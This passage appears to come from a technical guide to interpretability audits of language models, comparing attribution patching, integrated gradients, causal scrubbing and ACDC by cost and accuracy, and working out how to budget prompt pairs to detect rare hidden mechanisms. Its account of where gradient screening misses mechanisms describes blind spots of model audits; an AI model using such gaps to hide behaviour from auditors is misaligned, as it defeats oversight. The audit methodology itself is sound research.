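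The guarantee doesn't cover components that interact. Suppose the output is the product of two activations, and both fall from 1 to 0. Patching either one alone changes the output by −1. Both path methods give each component −0.5, because the two activations fall together along the path and share the total change of −1. Plain attribution patching gives the correct −1 for each.

In forward-pass equivalents, counting a backward pass as two, the costs for GPT-2 small are:

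| Method | One pair | 2,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Exact patching of every edge, with caching | 32,493 | 65 million |
| Attribution patching | 4 | 8,000 |
| Integrated gradients or conductance, five steps | about 16 | 32,000 |

### What the approximation loses

Méloux and colleagues had enough compute to calculate exact scores only for GPT-2 small. Their figures imply that attribution patching often needs more than four times as many pairs as exact patching for the same relative precision, because its scores vary more from pair to pair. It still takes far less compute, since scoring 400 pairs with attribution patching takes the equivalent of 1,600 passes, while scoring 100 pairs exactly takes 3.2 million.

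Averaging over more pairs doesn't correct a bias in attribution patching. In the a² example, if a is 0 on every clean input, attribution patching gives zero for every pair, so the average is zero however many pairs are used.

The approximation can also be biased in either direction. In GPT-2 small, Méloux and colleagues found that the approximate scores were generally smaller than the exact ones. For a small model that completes code documentation, Syed and colleagues concluded that the approximation made effects look about twice as large as they were. The two sets of scores were only weakly related in that model, with exact patching explaining 27 per cent of the variation. Researchers therefore can't correct the approximate scores by multiplying them all by one number.

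Attribution patching can still find useful circuits. Averaged over three tasks, its circuits matched hand-found ones better than those from ACDC, the algorithm that removes edges one at a time. Hanna and colleagues tested faithfulness instead, with less encouraging results. On subject-verb agreement, attribution patching's circuits were completely unfaithful until they had 1,000 edges, partly because the method gave a low score to the essential edge from the embeddings to the first MLP. Integrated gradients avoided that failure. On indirect object identification, with faithfulness measured by logit difference, circuits from exact patching quickly passed 0.8, while those from both gradient methods levelled off at 0.6.

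Exact scores didn't always produce the most faithful circuit. On a task about categories, such as completing "diamonds, and other" with "gems", integrated gradients did. Hanna and colleagues caution that this circuit may score well because it leaves out heads that work against the behaviour. They also found that scores from integrated gradients correlated better with the exact effects than those from plain attribution patching, but didn't consistently estimate them with less error.

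The evidence for CEAP concerns its stability. Wu and colleagues drew four sets of 1,000 prompts from a larger dataset and compared the circuits found with each. CEAP's circuits overlapped at least as much as those from integrated gradients, with similar faithfulness. A stable estimator can still miss the same mechanism every time, so an auditor would also want to compare CEAP's scores with exact patching.

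### Mechanisms that gradients miss

Kramár and colleagues identified two common causes of missed components. The first is saturated attention. Suppose a head puts 99.9 per cent of its attention on one token because that token's attention score is 7 points above the only alternative. Small changes to the score barely change the attention, so the gradient is close to zero. If patching removes the lead, the attention falls to 50 per cent, but the gradient predicts a fall of only 0.6 percentage points, about 78 times too small.

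The fix is to recalculate the attention exactly and use gradients only for the rest of the network. Doing this for all queries and keys takes less computation than two extra forward passes.

The second cause is cancellation between a component's direct and indirect effects. A component may affect the output directly by +1.0 and through later layers by −0.9, for a total of +0.1. If the approximation overstates the indirect effect by a tenth, the total becomes +0.01, and the component drops far down the ranking. Kramár and colleagues repeat the backward pass once for each layer, blocking the gradient through that layer, and average the absolute values of the results. In GPT-2 small this would add 12 backward passes. With both fixes, a pair would take less computation than 30 forward passes.

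The choice of output measure can also make every gradient zero. KL divergence from the model's own clean predictions reaches its minimum, zero, on the clean input, so its gradient there is zero for every component. Attribution patching therefore can't use this measure, but integrated gradients can because they also use gradients at points away from the clean input.

Redundancy can also make exact patching miss components. In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) built a tiny transformer in which either of two heads is enough to produce the output. A gradient method found neither head, and ACDC, which uses exact patching, found only one.

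Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, trace most of the approximation error to how later parts of the network respond to the patch, rather than to the patched component's nonlinearity. They propose a reliability score that compares the second-order term of that response with the original estimate. A score near 1 means the error may be as large as the estimate. Adding the second-order term to the estimate corrects most of the error when the patch is small, and for larger patches they split the change into steps. In Llama-3.1-8B, five steps reduced the error by up to 82 per cent. They estimate that integrated gradients takes about 25 GPU-days per task in models of that size.

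Zhang and Wang suggest correcting only the components that the score flags. But calculating the score already requires calculating the correction, so limiting it to flagged components saves no computation. The correction takes one forward and two backward passes, while an exact patch of one component takes one forward pass. For a few flagged components, exact patching is simpler and leaves no approximation error.

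### Why causal scrubbing can grow exponentially

Causal scrubbing gives every path through the network its own copy of the components on it. If k components each feed all the later ones, a path can include or skip each of them, so there are 2ᵏ paths. Ten components give 1,024 paths, and 20 give more than a million.

The amount of computation depends on how much of this tree is important under the hypothesis. Redwood Research's full hypothesis about the parenthesis checker combined up to 51 inputs in a single scrubbed run. Heads 1.0 and 2.0 each used four, head 2.1 used 42 (one for each position), and everything else shared one. Each path needs only part of a forward pass, so the run takes less computation than 51 full passes. Unimportant parts also take little computation, because the researcher can store their activations from ordinary runs. The researcher has to recompute the important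 parts each time because they receive a new mixture of inputs.

ACDC avoids the tree by testing only hypotheses about whether each edge matters. Edges that matter carry their values from the current run, and all the others take theirs from the same corrupted input. Each test therefore mixes just two inputs and needs one forward pass per pair. ACDC can find which edges a behaviour needs, but it can't test a claim about what they represent, such as "this head checks whether the counts are equal".

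The published ACDC algorithm tests each edge once, so its computation is proportional to the number of edges, although Syed and colleagues describe it as exponential in the number of components. For 100 pairs in GPT-2 small, it needs about 3.2 million passes, the same as exact scoring. The tests have to run in order, since each removal changes the circuit that the next test starts from.

### How to split a budget

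Suppose creating a family costs F and running one pair costs c. An auditor who draws n pairs from each of K families spends K(F + nc). Let b be the standard deviation between families and w the standard deviation within them. The variance of the overall mean is (b² + w²/n)/K, as in the earlier formula. Substituting K = budget/(F + nc) gives

variance × budget = b²F + w²c + b²cn + w²F/n

Only the last two terms depend on n, and their sum is smallest when they are equal. That happens at

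n = (w/b) × √(F/c)

If the two deviations are equal and a new family costs as much as 100 pairs, the best number is 10 pairs per family. The total budget doesn't appear in the formula, so an auditor with more money should add families and keep n the same. With both deviations equal to 1 and enough money for 11,000 pairs, the options compare as follows:

| Pairs per family | Families | Standard error |
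|---|---|---|
| 1 | 108 | 0.136 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.105 |
| 100 | 55 | 0.136 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.316 |

Any number of pairs from 5 to 20 gives a standard error within about 3 per cent of the lowest possible, so rough estimates of the computation required are good enough.

The choice of method changes c a lot. Suppose a family takes $100 of someone's time, and a GPU that rents for $2 an hour runs 1,000 forward passes a second. Scoring every edge exactly on one pair then costs about 1.8 cents, and the best number of pairs per family is 74. If the same scoring cost 1,000 times as much in a larger model, the best number would be two. With attribution patching in the smaller model, it is about 6,700, although most of those pairs would add almost no precision.

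An auditor looking for a rare mechanism needs a different formula, because this one minimises the error in an average. Suppose the mechanism responds to 5 per cent of the pairs in some families and none in the rest. If patching detects every response, testing n pairs from a family that engages the mechanism will detect it with probability 1 − 0.95ⁿ. The auditor should then minimise the total computation per family divided by this probability. If each family again adds a fixed amount of computation equal to that of 100 pairs, the best number is about 41 pairs per family. If the auditor finds nothing, the upper limit on the share of families that engage the mechanism is about 4 per cent, compared with 7 per cent for the same budget with 10 pairs per family.

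### The cost of writing contrasts

Some families are easier to enlarge than others. Hanna and colleagues used an existing program to generate 1,000 sentences for indirect object identification, but their task of matching capitals to countries had only 190 examples because the number of countries is limited. For the task about categories, they started from hand-compiled lists, discarded the prompts that GPT-2 small barely got right, and kept 198. When Wu and colleagues repeated the set-up, they left out three of the six datasets because these had too few samples.

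Researchers also need time to check that the model can do the task, that the edit changes what it is meant to change, and that patching everything removes the behaviour. Causal scrubbing also requires them to write a formal hypothesis and a program to test it. Shlegeris called the method "moderately annoying to implement" and gave this as one likely reason few people had built on it.

### Screening, then confirming

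Kramár and colleagues recommend using attribution patching to decide which components to patch exactly. Syed and colleagues also got better results by running ACDC on the edges that attribution patching had kept. For 20 families of 100 pairs in GPT-2 small, an auditor could proceed like this:

1. Score every edge with attribution patching, at a cost equivalent to 8,000 forward passes. Keep each family's scores separate.
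2. Take the edges with the largest scores in any family, say 500 in total, and patch them exactly on fresh pairs from every family. This takes about a million passes.
3. Patch random groups of the remaining edges to look for effects that the screening missed. With 100 groups, this takes 200,000 passes.

The total is about 1.2 million passes, or 2 per cent of the number needed for exact scoring. Step 3 follows a diagnostic that Kramár and colleagues use to put a statistical limit on the size of the effects they may have missed. The diagnostic can fail because opposite effects within a group can cancel.

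A mechanism now has to pass both the screening and exact patching, which lowers the sensitivity of the audit. If the screening keeps 80 per cent of the real mechanisms and exact patching detects 90 per cent of those, the overall sensitivity is 72 per cent. With 300 independent contrasts and no findings, the upper limit on the share of contrasts that engage a mechanism rises from 1.1 to 1.4 per cent. An auditor who uses planted mechanisms to measure sensitivity should therefore put them through the screening as well.
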